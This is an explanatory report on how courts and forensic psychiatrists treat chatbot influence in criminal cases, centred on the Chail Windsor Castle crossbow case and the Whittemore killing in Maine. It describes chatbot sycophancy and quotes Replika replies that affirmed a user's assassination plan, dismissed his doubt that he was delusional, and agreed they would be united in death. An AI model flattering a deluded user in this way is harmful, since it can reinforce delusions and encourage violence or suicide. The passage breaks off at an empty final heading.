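# How courts and forensic psychiatrists have treated chatbot influence in criminal cases

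## How criminal courts judge a disturbed mind, and where a chatbot can enter the case

Since 2021 criminal courts have had to deal with a new kind of evidence, long conversations that a defendant had with a chatbot before the offence. A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Recent ones run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text how to continue a conversation. Some defendants used a companion chatbot, which serves as a friend, partner or confidant. The man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 was one of them. Others used a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT in much the same way. Prosecutors have used chat logs, the stored records of these conversations, to prove planning, and defence lawyers have used them to show mental illness or encouragement by the chatbot.

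The cases turn on a small amount of psychiatry and rather more law.

### Psychosis, delusion and sycophancy

Psychosis is a mental state in which a person loses contact with reality, typically through hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there) or delusions (false beliefs that do not yield to contrary evidence). An annex to the Sentencing Council's *Sentencing offenders with mental disorders, developmental disorders, or neurological impairments* describes the main disorders for judges in England and Wales. It says that people with schizophrenia remain fully conscious and that persecutory delusions are probably the most common kind. In delusional disorder, a single delusion may be the only abnormality, and others can easily miss it. A person can therefore write lucid, well-spelled messages to a chatbot for months while psychotic the whole time.

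Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) traces it to a common training method in which human ratings steer the model towards replies that users like, and users like agreement. Sycophancy is harmless or merely irritating for most users, but with a deluded user it can become delusion reinforcement, in which the model's replies confirm or elaborate the delusion and so strengthen it, whether or not they started it.

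A chatbot can be involved in a delusion in three ways. It may start one in a person who had no such belief before the conversations. It may strengthen an existing one by agreeing with it and supplying further reasons. Or it may only appear in the delusion's content, as when a man whose illness has other causes becomes convinced that a chatbot is a spirit. Tong and colleagues note in their review that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century. A delusion about a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused anything. They also conclude that researchers cannot reliably separate the three possibilities using existing reports. "AI psychosis", the popular label for psychosis that appears or worsens during heavy chatbot use, covers all three. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and the clinical evidence behind it is still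 thin.

### Fitness to stand trial

A court may have to consider three questions about a defendant's mental state. Fitness to stand trial concerns whether he can take part in the proceedings now. Responsibility concerns his mental state at the time of the act. Culpability, the degree of blame a judge assigns to a convicted defendant, is considered at sentencing. The answers can differ because illness fluctuates. A man may have been acutely psychotic at the time of the act in March but well enough, after treatment, to follow his trial in November.

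In England and Wales the judge decides whether a defendant is fit to stand trial, and can find him unfit only on the evidence of at least two doctors. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Mental Health*, lists the abilities that matter: understanding the charges, deciding how to plead, challenging jurors, instructing lawyers, following the proceedings and giving evidence. If the defendant is unfit, there is no ordinary trial, and a jury considers only whether he did the act, not his intent. If he did it, the court may send him to hospital, put him under supervision or discharge him. That outcome is not a conviction, and prosecutors may be able to resume the case if he recovers in hospital.

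American courts call the same question competence. They hold incompetent defendants in a mental institution until the defendants can participate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Insanity Defense*.

A defendant can be mentally ill and still fit to stand trial. The Supreme Court of Canada considered the limits in *R. v. Bharwani* (2025), the case of a man with a long psychiatric history who had killed his roommate. The majority held that a fit defendant must be able to make and communicate decisions based on reality. The decisions need not be good or in the defendant's own interest, but delusions and other symptoms must not overwhelm him while he makes them.

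Bharwani's case also shows that fitness and responsibility are separate questions. After a jury found him fit to stand trial, he argued that he had not been criminally responsible for the killing. Two defence psychiatrists testified that psychosis had prevented him from understanding that it was morally wrong. The Crown's psychiatrist agreed that he had schizophrenia but thought he had been capable of appreciating the nature and quality of his actions. The trial jury convicted him of first-degree murder, and six of the nine Supreme Court judges upheld the conviction.

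### Responsibility at the time of the act

Most serious crimes require a state of mind as well as an act, such as an intention to kill. A defendant with psychosis often still had that intention. The Crown Prosecution Service points out that a person who repeatedly strikes another probably intends to injure him, even if the attacker is legally insane. The insanity defence therefore depends on what the defendant understood about his act rather than on his intention.

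English courts still apply the M'Naghten Rules, which senior judges set out for the House of Lords in 1843. A defendant is presumed sane unless he proves, on the balance of probabilities, that a disease of the mind gave him such a defect of reason that he did not know what he was doing, or did not know that it was wrong. The standard example of not knowing what one is doing is a man who cuts a throat believing he is slicing bread, but the harder arguments are about what "wrong" means.

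The Court of Appeal settled two of them in *R v Keal* (2022). Jonathan Keal had attacked his parents and grandmother, apologising as he did so, and believed among other things that the devil possessed him. All four psychiatrists agreed that he was psychotic and deluded, had a disease of the mind, and knew the nature and quality of his actions. They split two to two on whether he knew he was doing wrong. The jury convicted him of three attempted murders.

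On appeal his lawyer argued that a man who believes he has no choice should count as insane even if he knows his act is wrong. The judges rejected this because feeling compelled is no defence under the Rules, and said any change would be up to Parliament. They also held that "wrong" has both a legal and a moral meaning, so the defence fails if the defendant knew either that his act was a crime or that ordinary people would think it wrong. An earlier defendant, Windle, had killed his suicidal wife and may have thought it a kindness, but he was convicted because his remark that he supposed he would hang for it showed he knew it was a crime.

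Another passage in the Rules is relevant to chatbots because it makes the content of a delusion matter. Where a defendant has one particular delusion and is otherwise sane, the court treats him as if the imagined facts were real. He escapes punishment if he kills a man whom he wrongly believes to be in the act of killing him, but not if he kills in revenge for an imagined injury to his character and fortune. On this reasoning, chatbot replies that turn a vague suspicion into a belief in imminent attack could excuse a defendant who would otherwise be punished. But the Court of Appeal added in Keal that a court assessing the facts as the deluded defendant saw them must still ask whether he knew he was doing wrong.

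The test is worded differently in Maine, where a man who used ChatGPT heavily killed his wife in 2025. Under the Maine Legislature's *Insanity*, the section of the state's criminal code on this defence, a defendant is not criminally responsible if mental disease or defect left him without "substantial capacity to appreciate the wrongfulness" of his conduct. On its face this is more generous than M'Naghten, since a person can dimly know that an act is wrong and still lack substantial capacity to appreciate it. But only severely abnormal conditions that grossly and demonstrably impair a person's perception or understanding of reality qualify, and an abnormality that shows itself only in repeated crime or in heavy use of alcohol or drugs does not. Insanity is an affirmative defence in Maine, so the defence must raise and prove it. A defendant can combine it with a plea of not guilty, under the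 procedure in the Maine Legislature's *Public Law Chapter 263* of 2005, and so contest both the charge and his responsibility.

Section 16 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985) excuses a person whose mental disorder made them incapable of appreciating the nature and quality of the act or of knowing that it was wrong. Whichever side raises the issue must prove it on the balance of probabilities. The wording resembles M'Naghten, but Canadian courts have not settled how broadly it applies. *The Defence of Mental Disorder* (Welsh, 2024) describes a recent split among them over *R v Oommen*, the Supreme Court decision that has guided how courts apply the section for three decades.

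Courts can still restrict a defendant's freedom after any of these findings. After a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity, an English Crown Court must choose between a hospital order, a supervision order and an absolute discharge. In Canada, a person found "not criminally responsible on account of mental disorder" may face detention or conditions until he is no longer a significant danger to society, according to the Canadian legal text *Mental Disorder and Automatism*.

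### Diminished responsibility

In English law, diminished responsibility is a partial defence that reduces murder to manslaughter. The defendant must prove that he had an abnormality of mental functioning arising from a recognised medical condition, and that it helps to explain the killing. The abnormality must have substantially impaired his ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgment or control himself. Voluntary drunkenness does not qualify. Because the defence applies only to murder, it is not available to someone like Keal, whose victims survived.

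A judge cannot make a hospital order or a hybrid order for murder, but can choose any sentencing option for manslaughter. In a June 2026 consultation, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed that a successful partial defence to first-degree murder should lead to a conviction for "murder with a partial defence" instead of manslaughter, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Final recommendations should come in 2028, according to Rozenberg in *Murder, she wrote*, so courts continue to apply the existing law.

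### Hospital, prison, or one and then the other

At sentence, an English judge has to decide how far a disorder lowers the offender's culpability. The Sentencing Council requires a sufficient connection between the disorder and the offence, and suggests asking whether the disorder impaired the offender's ability to exercise judgement, make rational choices or understand the consequences of his actions. Some serious disorders turn out to have nothing to do with the crime. For an adult who needs hospital treatment, the main choices are these:

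| Sentence or order | Where it begins | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital order | In hospital, for treatment and without punishment; six months at first, then renewable | The treating clinician, hospital managers or a tribunal, among others, can discharge the patient |
| Hospital order with restrictions | In hospital, with no end date | The Justice Secretary or a tribunal must authorise discharge |
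| Hybrid order | In hospital, under a sentence of imprisonment | After recovery the offender generally moves to prison; ordinary release rules or the Parole Board then apply |
| Imprisonment | In prison, with possible transfer to hospital | Ordinary release rules or the Parole Board |

In *Rex v Valdo Calocane* (2024), the Court of Appeal treated the strength of the link between illness and offence as the key factor in choosing between a restricted hospital order and a hybrid order. Calocane had killed three people in Nottingham and tried to kill three others. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter by reason of diminished responsibility, and the judge made a restricted hospital order. The Solicitor General, a government law officer, asked for a hybrid order instead, pointing to Calocane's planning and his purchase of knives. The appeal judges refused. Schizophrenia was the only cause anyone had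 identified, with no drugs, blameworthy failure to take medication or motive involved, and the planning was part of the psychotic episode. All the medical experts also thought a restricted hospital order would protect the public better than a hybrid order.

A person who would have harmed no one without an illness can still be punished. English judges work on the principle that such a person may retain some responsibility, and they can impose a hybrid order when treatment and punishment both seem necessary. A failed insanity defence does not always lead to prison either. Keal, for example, was convicted on all counts but received a hospital order with restrictions.

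### What the experts may decide

Courts learn about a defendant's mind mostly from forensic psychiatrists and forensic psychologists, who assess defendants and give evidence. Only psychiatrists are medical doctors, which matters in England because an insanity verdict and a hospital order each require evidence from two doctors.

An expert can describe symptoms, offer a diagnosis and explain how an illness affects reasoning, but does not make the final judgement. One of the prosecution psychiatrists in Keal said he could assess whether the defendant was capable of telling right from wrong, but the jury had to decide whether the defendant had in fact done so. English experts also generally may not testify that a defendant is telling the truth.

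At sentencing, too, the decision belongs to the judge rather than the psychiatrist. In *R v Arbria Baja* (2025), a rape case that reached the Court of Appeal, a judge had made a hospital order on the recommendation of a psychiatrist who had assessed the offender by video call, without his medical records. Prosecution counsel had told the judge that he had to act on that evidence, but the Court of Appeal held that he did not. A doctor can explain how a hospital order would work in practice, but the punishment an offence deserves and the protection of the public are matters for the judge. A psychiatrist's opinion on the link between illness and crime helps the judge but does not settle the question.

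Baja's case shows the risk of relying on a quick assessment. Staff at the hospital then watched him for about twelve weeks and saw no sign of significant mental disorder. The appeal judges replaced the hospital order with five years in prison and a further three on extended licence, meaning supervision after release. Clinicians have to consider malingering, the feigning or exaggeration of symptoms for gain, whenever a diagnosis could spare the defendant prison. Prosecutors routinely ask whether an expert considered deception and why the expert ruled it out.

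### Four uses of a chat log

Prosecutors have long used defendants' own words to prove intent and planning, and a chatbot log can supply them. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its prosecutors to look for thoughts recorded in documents or "electronic communications". A log may contain a target, a date and a question about weapons. It may also show that the user expected arrest, which in England is directly relevant to whether he knew the act was unlawful. But proof of planning does not rule out psychosis, as Calocane's case shows, because someone can carefully prepare an attack that makes sense only within a delusion.

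Lawyers can also offer the log as evidence of the defendant's mental state. Psychiatrists often meet a defendant months after the event, when he may have recovered, worsened or learned what would help his case. The messages are dated and were written before he faced a trial, so they can show when a belief appeared and whether it grew stronger. In Keal, one prosecution expert doubted the strength of the defendant's delusion. The expert called it "budgeable" because the defendant seemed to reconsider when his father begged him to stop. A log could supply similar evidence if the chatbot disagreed with the defendant. A sycophantic chatbot may never have disagreed, in which case psychiatrists can learn little from the log about whether he would have reconsidered. Users also write fiction and role-play with chatbots, so a strange message is not necessarily a symptom.

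Defence lawyers can also use chatbot evidence in a third way, usually at sentencing, to show that the chatbot encouraged the defendant. They argue that a lonely or ill person deserves less blame if a chatbot approved a plan that almost any human listener would have objected to. This can mitigate the sentence, but it is not a defence. The nearest defence in English law is duress, which requires threats or circumstances that would have overcome a person of reasonable firmness and is unavailable for murder and attempted murder. Flattery falls far short of that standard. The mitigation argument is stronger when the encouragement acted on a disorder that already impaired the defendant's judgement, because the judge then has a recognised reason to find the defendant less culpable.

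Finally, the log can be used to blame the company. Victims' families may rely on it in a civil suit, and a prosecutor may examine it to see whether the company committed an offence. The most important questions are exactly what the chatbot replied, whether it refused requests or gave warnings, and whether it started the delusion, strengthened it or merely featured in it. The company is much less to blame if the chatbot only featured in a delusion that the user would have formed anyway. Even if the company is at fault, that does not in itself excuse the user.

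A hypothetical case shows how the same words can be put to these competing uses. A man becomes convinced that his neighbour is pumping gas through the wall to kill him. One night he writes to a chatbot that he has to stop the neighbour before morning, and before the police can get in the way. The chatbot replies that he is right to trust his instincts. An hour later he kills the neighbour with a hammer.

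The prosecutor treats the message as proof that he had an intention and a deadline and knew the police would stop him, and therefore that he knew he was breaking the law. The defence psychiatrist sees an active persecutory delusion, in which the neighbour is already killing him and the police may be part of the plot. If the jury accepts that he believed he was under attack and did not know he was doing wrong, he is not guilty by reason of insanity. If it finds that he did know, he can still argue diminished responsibility, and his lawyer can cite the chatbot's reply in mitigation. The neighbour's family can use the same reply against the company. If the chatbot had instead urged him to ring a doctor and warned him that an attack would be a crime, the prosecutor would cite its reply.

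## The Windsor Castle break-in: three psychiatrists, one chatbot and a nine-year sentence

In the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, the prosecution and defence drew opposite conclusions from the same chat log. On Christmas morning in 2021, Chail, then 19, climbed into the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent much of that month writing to a companion chatbot called Sarai. The prosecutor, Alison Morgan, argued that he had known throughout that Sarai was a program. A psychiatrist instructed by the defence thought the relationship was one of the signs that he had lost contact with reality.

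In February 2023 Chail pleaded guilty at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign under the Treason Act 1842, having an offensive weapon, and making threats to kill. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury considered his state of mind. Insanity would have been hard to prove anyway, because he had apologised in advance for the killing, and diminished responsibility applies only to murder. His illness could therefore affect only his culpability, and the judge had to establish the facts about it himself. He heard psychiatric evidence over six days and gave his findings on 5 October 2023 in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the fullest public account of the case.

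### A plan older than the chatbot

Chail told one psychiatrist that he had thought about doing something to the Royal Family since primary school. On a family visit to Amritsar in 2018, he became angry about the 1919 massacre there, when British troops fired on a crowd of thousands. *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (Melley, 2023) reports that they killed as many as 1,500 people. Chail later told the prosecution's psychiatrist that he had decided in early 2021 to avenge the massacre by killing the Queen, which would also give his life a purpose. He combined this with ideas from Star Wars about destroying old empires. He came to identify as a Sith, one of the villains of the films, and called himself Darth Chailus.

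Chail's first practical steps were job applications. He applied to the Royal Marines and the Royal Navy in February 2021, to the Ministry of Defence Police on 9 March and to the Army in April. The police rejected him in a letter dated 13 April. The other three applications were withdrawn, although Chail said the Army had rejected him and had raised concerns about his liver. He also started and abandoned an application to the Grenadier Guards. He wrote in his journal that readers could probably guess why he had chosen that regiment, and that he wanted to get closer to his target.

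In September he searched the internet for "Sandringham Christmas". Sandringham was the Queen's country estate in Norfolk. Sometime between the applications and December, he tried to get a firearm on the dark web. On 9 November he bought the crossbow online, had it sent to a workplace instead of his home, and practised with it. A laboratory later found that its bolt went five and a half inches into simulated flesh at 20 metres. In early December he bought an emergency escape ladder and a spray for masking human scent.

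Chail joined the chatbot app Replika on 2 December, 23 days after ordering the crossbow and 23 days before his arrest. By then he had a target, a motive and a weapon, so the chatbot cannot have supplied them. It could still have affected how firmly he kept to the plan, when he carried it out and how he felt about dying.

### What Sarai replied

Replika lets users design an artificial companion, choosing its gender and appearance, and talk to it as a friend or partner. According to Vice, its replies draw on both the company's own language model and scripted dialogue. ChatGPT did not yet exist. BreakingNews.ie reported from the hearing that Chail and Sarai exchanged 5,280 messages, which works out at about 230 a day. They exchanged sexually explicit messages almost every night from 8 to 22 December.

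The judge cited extracts by date. The prosecution also gave exchanges to journalists, and the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reproduces several. On 5 December Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still thought he was a good person and still loved him. Sarai replied, "Absolutely I do."

On 11 December he said he was testing something to hide his scent. Sarai asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose. He answered that he would probably die and that this was part of the purpose. Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. In the same conversation he talked about the two of them meeting after death, and called himself a "sad, pathetic, murderous Sikh Sith assassin who wants to die".

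Two days later he asked whether Sarai thought he was mad, delusional, insecure or all three. It said it did not think so. On 14 December he described tuning his car radio to static and hearing voices come through.

On 17 December Chail wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot, Sarai, replied, "That's very wise," with a nod written in as a stage direction. The BBC quoted this reply, but the judge did not. When Chail asked why, Sarai said it knew he was very well trained. The BBC's live coverage of the sentencing (2023) includes two more exchanges, both undated. In one, Chail asked whether he had to try to do it, and the chatbot answered "you have to". In the other, it said it thought he could succeed "even if she's at Windsor".

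On 18 December Chail began to doubt the relationship. He wrote that Sarai loved him because of its programming, and asked how much of it had been a lie. Sarai answered that it was an AI, "a robot through and through". He asked whether its love had ever been real. The next day Sarai wrote that their love was real, and Chail wanted to hear that it loved him for himself, not because of its programming.

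On 22 December he asked Sarai whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. He replied that they might meet sooner than expected and would then be "together forever". He booked his train to Windsor the same day. On 24 December he told Sarai that he would die the next day. It answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

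Sarai's replies contradict one another about whether Chail should die and whether Sarai was real, and are consistent only in their affection for him, so they do not amount to a steady push towards the killing. Valentina Pitardi, a University of Surrey researcher who has studied Replika, told the BBC that AI friends always agree with their users and so reinforce what the users already think. That is a little too strong for these exchanges, since Sarai objected to Chail's dying and admitted to being a robot. But it did not keep to either position, and the conversations that the judge or the BBC reported include no objection to killing the Queen. The clearest missed chance may have been on 13 December, when Chail himself raised the possibility that he was delusional and Sarai dismissed it.

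The conversations are harder to interpret because they could have been role play. Sarai had suggested romantic role play on 9 December, and a user who says he is a Sith assassin could well be inventing a character. Most users would want the program to continue the story in such a case. But Chail had a real crossbow and had also written that he wanted to die.

### Christmas Day

On 21 December Chail filmed himself at home holding the crossbow and wearing a metal mask he had ordered from a forge. In a distorted voice, he apologised for what he would do and said he would assassinate the Queen in revenge for those who died in 1919 and for others killed or humiliated because of their race. Two days later he took an early train to Windsor, after telling his family he was starting training with the Royal Marines.

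He stayed at a Travelodge, and at 01:52 on 25 December he tried to email his journal to his sister. In it he called himself a "delusional mad bastard" who believed he belonged to a group from a film franchise, and asked who he thought he was. He wrote that the mask was his true face and that no one should remove it after that day. He said he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai.

The journal is difficult to use as evidence because it was a draft email and nobody knows exactly when he wrote each entry. In one place he noted that he would "remove the parts of me lying", and both sides accepted that he might have rewritten some of it to fit a particular story.

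Chail left the hotel soon after three and used the ladder to get into the grounds. At 08:06 he sent the video to his sister and about thirty other people. Minutes later a police protection officer saw him walking slowly through the grounds and asked if he could help. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. The officer drew a Taser and shouted at him to drop the crossbow, which was loaded with the safety catch off. Chail dropped it.

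In police interviews two months later, Chail said he had given himself up. He said he had been hiding in what he considered the perfect position when he remembered "the woman" telling him earlier in the month that his purpose was to live. "I just knew right then that my purpose wasn't to kill anyone," he said. He denied that he had surrendered because the plan was failing.

The log supports part of this, since Sarai's message of 11 December contains the words he remembered. The judge accepted the explanation, but The Independent's *Teen who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow* reports that Jonathan Hafferty, the psychiatrist instructed by the defence, doubted that Chail would really have tried to assassinate her. Hafferty's reasons were that Chail expected guards to kill him first and was surprised to get so far.

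Chail gave those interviews on 25 and 28 February 2022, shortly before he began antipsychotic medication. At the start of that month, he had still reported that Sarai was present. He was probably still deluded about Sarai when he explained why he had stopped. If so, the same belief led him to take seriously both Sarai's encouragement and its one clear objection.

### Three psychiatrists

Police arrested Chail, and a nurse recommended his detention under the Mental Health Act. The doctors who assessed him that day thought he was psychotic. He spent five weeks at Ravenswood, a medium-secure unit, and moved to Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, on 1 February 2022. Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence had treated him there.

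| | Christian Brown | Nigel Blackwood | Jonathan Hafferty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact with Chail | In charge of his care at Broadmoor from November 2022 | Instructed by the prosecution; one four-hour interview in March 2023 | In charge of his care at Broadmoor from February to November 2022 |
| Psychosis | A first episode around the time of the offences | None | A progressive loss of contact with reality before the offences |
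| Depression | Mild to moderate | Mild to moderate at most | At least moderate, with suicidal thoughts |
| Autism | Present | Some traits, no diagnosis | Present, but not severe |
| The chatbot | Chail was particularly vulnerable to its encouragement | Chail could recognise it as an AI, but its support may have bolstered his intentions | The relationship was part of his loss of reality |
| Responsibility | Judgement impaired, though not completely | Not reduced | Judgement and self-control critically impaired |

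Much of the argument concerned four figures, three men and a woman, that Chail said he had known since childhood. He told doctors at Ravenswood that he had first heard the woman's voice after someone sexually abused him as a child.

The doctors there thought the figures might have begun as imaginary comforters. By December 2021 he believed that the woman and the Replika companion were the same person, and that the app could be an angel.

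Blackwood classed these experiences as pseudo-hallucinations, which the person recognises as unreal. Chail had told him that he never truly believed in the figures, that their voices were inside his head and that he could control them. They eased his loneliness. Blackwood also noted that the three men had disappeared before Chail took any antipsychotic medication, and that Chail showed no other signs of a first psychotic episode, such as disorganised behaviour or a decline in speech and emotional response.

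Hafferty had heard a different account. At Broadmoor in February 2022, Chail described voices that came from outside his head and felt that the angels really existed. For several months he continued to report that Sarai was real and that he could see and hear her. Brown gave weight to the fact that all the symptoms had gone after treatment, although he conceded that their pattern was unusual. *Star Wars 'crossbow assassin' admitted being on mission targeting Queen Elizabeth* (Rushton, 2023) reports that Brown named three features of psychosis in court: Chail's sense of being on a mission, his identification as a Sith and his relationship with Sarai. Brown said Chail had regarded the chatbot as "a conduit to a spiritual Sarai". This is a different mistake from thinking that a program is a person, because someone can know that an app runs on software and still believe that an angel speaks through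 it.

Blackwood cited Chail's question about programming, in the exchange of 18 December, as a sign that he knew what he was talking to, and found very little in the chat to suggest psychosis. Morgan went further, saying that Chail had been testing the technology and became emotional when it gave answers he did not expect. Hafferty accepted that Chail had tested reality but argued that he had then rejected the result. The chatbot, Sarai, told him it was a robot, and within a week he was again planning to join it after death. On the talk of angels, Hafferty told the court, "I just do not accept that is normal rational behaviour".

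Hafferty's reading covers more of the log because it includes the messages after 18 December. It is not conclusive, since a lonely person can know that a chatbot is artificial and still want to hear that it loves him. Blackwood may have been less certain in his testimony than in his report. According to the judge's summary, the report said that Chail retained the ability to recognise that he was interacting with AI, but BreakingNews.ie reported that Blackwood took a "neutral" position on whether Chail had realised this.

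Blackwood also used the sexual messages as medical evidence. Loss of libido is a symptom of severe depression, and he took the nightly exchanges as proof that Chail's sex drive was intact. He thought the careful planning and the apologies counted against a serious psychosis, and he took the phrase "delusional mad bastard" as a sign of insight. Hafferty suspected that Chail had altered parts of the journal to make the attack look like long-intended vengeance.

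Brown and Blackwood disagreed about the diagnosis but agreed that the chatbot may have encouraged Chail. Brown thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been especially open to its encouragement. Blackwood thought its supportive programming may have reinforced intentions that Chail already had. Both psychiatrists cautiously inferred this from the messages and from what Chail told them, and neither could know what he would have done without the app. The evidence of influence is probably strongest for his willingness to die. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife had been "quite a big motivating factor", and Sarai had agreed the night before the attack that they would be united.

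### Why the judge found him both psychotic and responsible

Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by 25 December. He gave weight to the three features Brown had named and to Chail's behaviour. Chail had arrived dressed as a Sith Lord, volunteered his intentions to the police and later refused to let hospital staff take the clothes away. The journal suggested that he believed he was becoming Darth Chailus, or that Darth Chailus was emerging from him.

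The judge also answered Blackwood's point about control. If Chail could control Sarai, he should have been able to summon her whenever he wished. Instead, she disappeared after he began medication, and the prospect of losing her had distressed him. The three men had disappeared earlier, possibly because the hospital was a calmer setting.

On the chatbot, the judge preferred Hafferty's argument. Chail had sometimes tested whether Sarai was real but had not accepted the results, and his belief that he was communicating with an angel through the app was a delusion. The judge thought it reasonably possible that imaginary friends from childhood had reappeared in a new form as Chail lost touch with reality. He did not find that Replika had created the delusion, though on this view the chatbot featured in it and perhaps strengthened it.

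Chail's responsibility was still "significant". The judge was sure that he had applied for the military and police jobs partly to get near the Royal Family, and that he was not psychotic at the time, since he was working, living at home and giving no cause for concern. The psychosis could not have begun before September 2021. It then developed gradually, with moments of insight, around a grievance and a plan that Chail already had. By Christmas his sense of being chosen to avenge the massacre had become delusional, but the idea of killing the Queen had not come from illness. He was also still organised enough to buy equipment and hide its purpose.

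The finding about early 2021 depends heavily on what Chail told Blackwood in March 2023. The judge believed him because Chail had no reason by then to make the plan seem older than it was. But Chail had told Brown that he planned the attack for two or three months, which would put the start of the planning in the autumn. He also speculated to Brown that he would not have committed the offence if he had got the police job. The two accounts are compatible if he formed the intention early and planned the details later.

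But the internet searches, the crossbow, the ladder and the journey to Windsor all fall in or after September, when Brown and Hafferty thought he was already psychotic. An intention that predates an illness is good evidence that the illness did not produce the idea, but weaker evidence that the person would have acted on it if he had stayed well. The judge dealt with this by treating the illness as reducing culpability without removing it.

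The timing of Chail's Replika use is much clearer than the timing of his psychosis. He bought the crossbow before he joined Replika, but he may already have been ill.

### The sentence in months

The Treason Act offence, which Parliament created after two men pointed pistols at Queen Victoria in 1842, has no sentencing guideline. The previous person sentenced for it, Marcus Sarjeant, received five years for firing blanks at Elizabeth II in 1981, according to the CPS's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*. For each count, Hilliard set a figure that allowed for Chail's age, remorse and lack of previous convictions. He then reduced it for mental disorder, took off a third for the guilty plea and adjusted for totality, the principle that the combined sentences must be proportionate to the offending as a whole.

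| Months in custody | Count 1: Treason Act | Count 2: weapon | Count 3: threats to kill | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal maximum | 84 | 48 | 120 | 252 |
| After age, remorse and clean record | 80 | 42 | 96 | 218 |
| After mental disorder | 66 | 35 | 80 | 181 |
| After guilty plea | 44 | 23 | 53 | 120 |
| After totality | 44 | 16 | 48 | 108 |

The sentences run consecutively, for a total of 108 months, or nine years. For mental disorder, the judge took 14 months off Count 1, 7 off Count 2 and 16 off Count 3, about a sixth in each case. If the later reductions are applied in the same proportions, Chail's illness shortened the final term by roughly two years.

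The judge set higher starting points because of the seriousness of the target. The guideline range ends at 30 months for the weapon offence and 84 months for the threats, and he started 12 months above each limit. Those 24 extra months were slightly more than the 23 he then deducted on the same two counts for mental disorder.

The judge made no separate reduction for the chatbot's influence and did not list its encouragement as a mitigating factor. His conclusions do not address Brown's opinion that Chail was particularly vulnerable to it, and the only reply from Sarai they mention is the one that led Chail to stop. He did not explain the omission. He may have thought that the encouragement mattered little because Chail already had the plan and the weapon, or that the reduction for mental disorder already covered it, since the belief about Sarai was part of the psychosis. In either case,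 a defendant seeking a lighter sentence because of a chatbot's influence would have to show how it acted on an illness. Replika's maker was not a party to the case, which the UK's terrorism reviewer has since discussed.

### Hospital first, then prison

Brown had recommended a hospital order, but the judge chose a hybrid order, under which Chail would stay at Broadmoor for treatment before moving to prison. Brown wanted to work with him on the childhood abuse to lower the risk of another psychotic episode, and the doctors expected this to take about 18 months. The judge thought a prison could then manage his condition with medication.

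Chail's early intention mattered here too. He had "harboured homicidal thoughts which he acted upon before he became psychotic", so successful treatment would not necessarily make him safe. In May 2024, the Court of Appeal left a restricted hospital order in place in the Nottingham case, where illness was the only cause anyone had identified.

Under the scheme the judge described, Chail must serve 30 months (half of the first two sentences) and then 32 months (two thirds of the third), including time in hospital, before the Parole Board can consider releasing him. After the custodial term he faces five years on licence. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's official page for the case, *R -v- Chail* (2023), has the sentencing remarks but no later judgment, so neither side appears to have appealed.

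## The Maine killing: a heavy ChatGPT user found not criminally responsible

Samuel Whittemore killed his wife and attacked his mother in Readfield, Maine, on 19 February 2025. Nearly eight months later, a judge found him not criminally responsible. The experts who testified about Whittemore agreed that he had been deluded, and one said he had reported using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day. Nobody has reported that he had a plan. In Chail's case, the psychiatrists disagreed about whether he was psychotic, and the judge held him responsible partly because his plan was older than his illness.

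### The attack

Whittemore was a 34-year-old engineer who had a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had worked for the rocket company SpaceX. He had never had a psychiatric diagnosis. He and his wife Margaux, 32, who had grown up in France, married in August 2024 and lived in Belfast, Maine. In February they spent five days with his parents in Readfield, and he had trouble sleeping on the last four nights.

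In May 2025 the court unsealed a detective's affidavit about the attack. According to the Bangor Daily News (2025) report on the affidavit, Margaux told her parents-in-law that her husband could not sleep. He later followed her downstairs in a rage and chased her and his mother, Dorothy, around the house, hitting them with a fire poker. Margaux ran outside, and police later found her body in the driveway. Dorothy fled upstairs and called 911, but her son found her, choked her and struck her with the poker. At one point he took the phone and recited a poem to the dispatcher. He escaped through a window when his father came home and confronted him. Dorothy, 67, arrived at the hospital in critical condition but later improved, according to the Maine State Police's *Arrest Made and Victims Identified in Readfield Homicide* (2025).

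In her 911 call that morning, Dorothy said her son was having a mental breakdown. Police found him naked in the road, shouting about murder and 1776, and an officer heard him call himself Jesus. He said he had murdered his wife and his mother, although his mother was alive. Later he told police, "I can't confront reality right now." The affidavit gave no motive, and the newspaper's account of it does not mention ChatGPT.

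### From indictment to hospital

Police charged Whittemore with murder the day after the attack. His first court appearance, due in late February, did not go ahead because his lawyer, Walter McKee, reported that Whittemore was not competent to take part. A judge ordered an evaluation. On 19 March, before his competency was decided, a grand jury indicted him for murder, aggravated attempted murder and aggravated assault.

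In April the forensic psychologist Robert Riley concluded that Whittemore was not competent to stand trial. The prosecution and the defence both accepted his conclusion. Justice Michaela Murphy of the Superior Court committed Whittemore to a state psychiatric hospital for treatment and arranged for reports on his progress. The charges remained in place.

By 16 October he had recovered enough for the case to continue, and Murphy said his competence was no longer an issue. He had to be competent before he could plead that he had been too ill in February to be responsible. He entered that plea after the mental health experts had testified, and Murphy accepted it the same day. A murder conviction in Maine would have meant a sentence of 25 years to life. Murphy instead committed him to the state's Department of Health and Human Services for treatment at one of its two psychiatric hospitals. He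 will stay until his treatment team considers him no longer a threat to himself or anyone else, and a judge agrees.

### What the experts told the court

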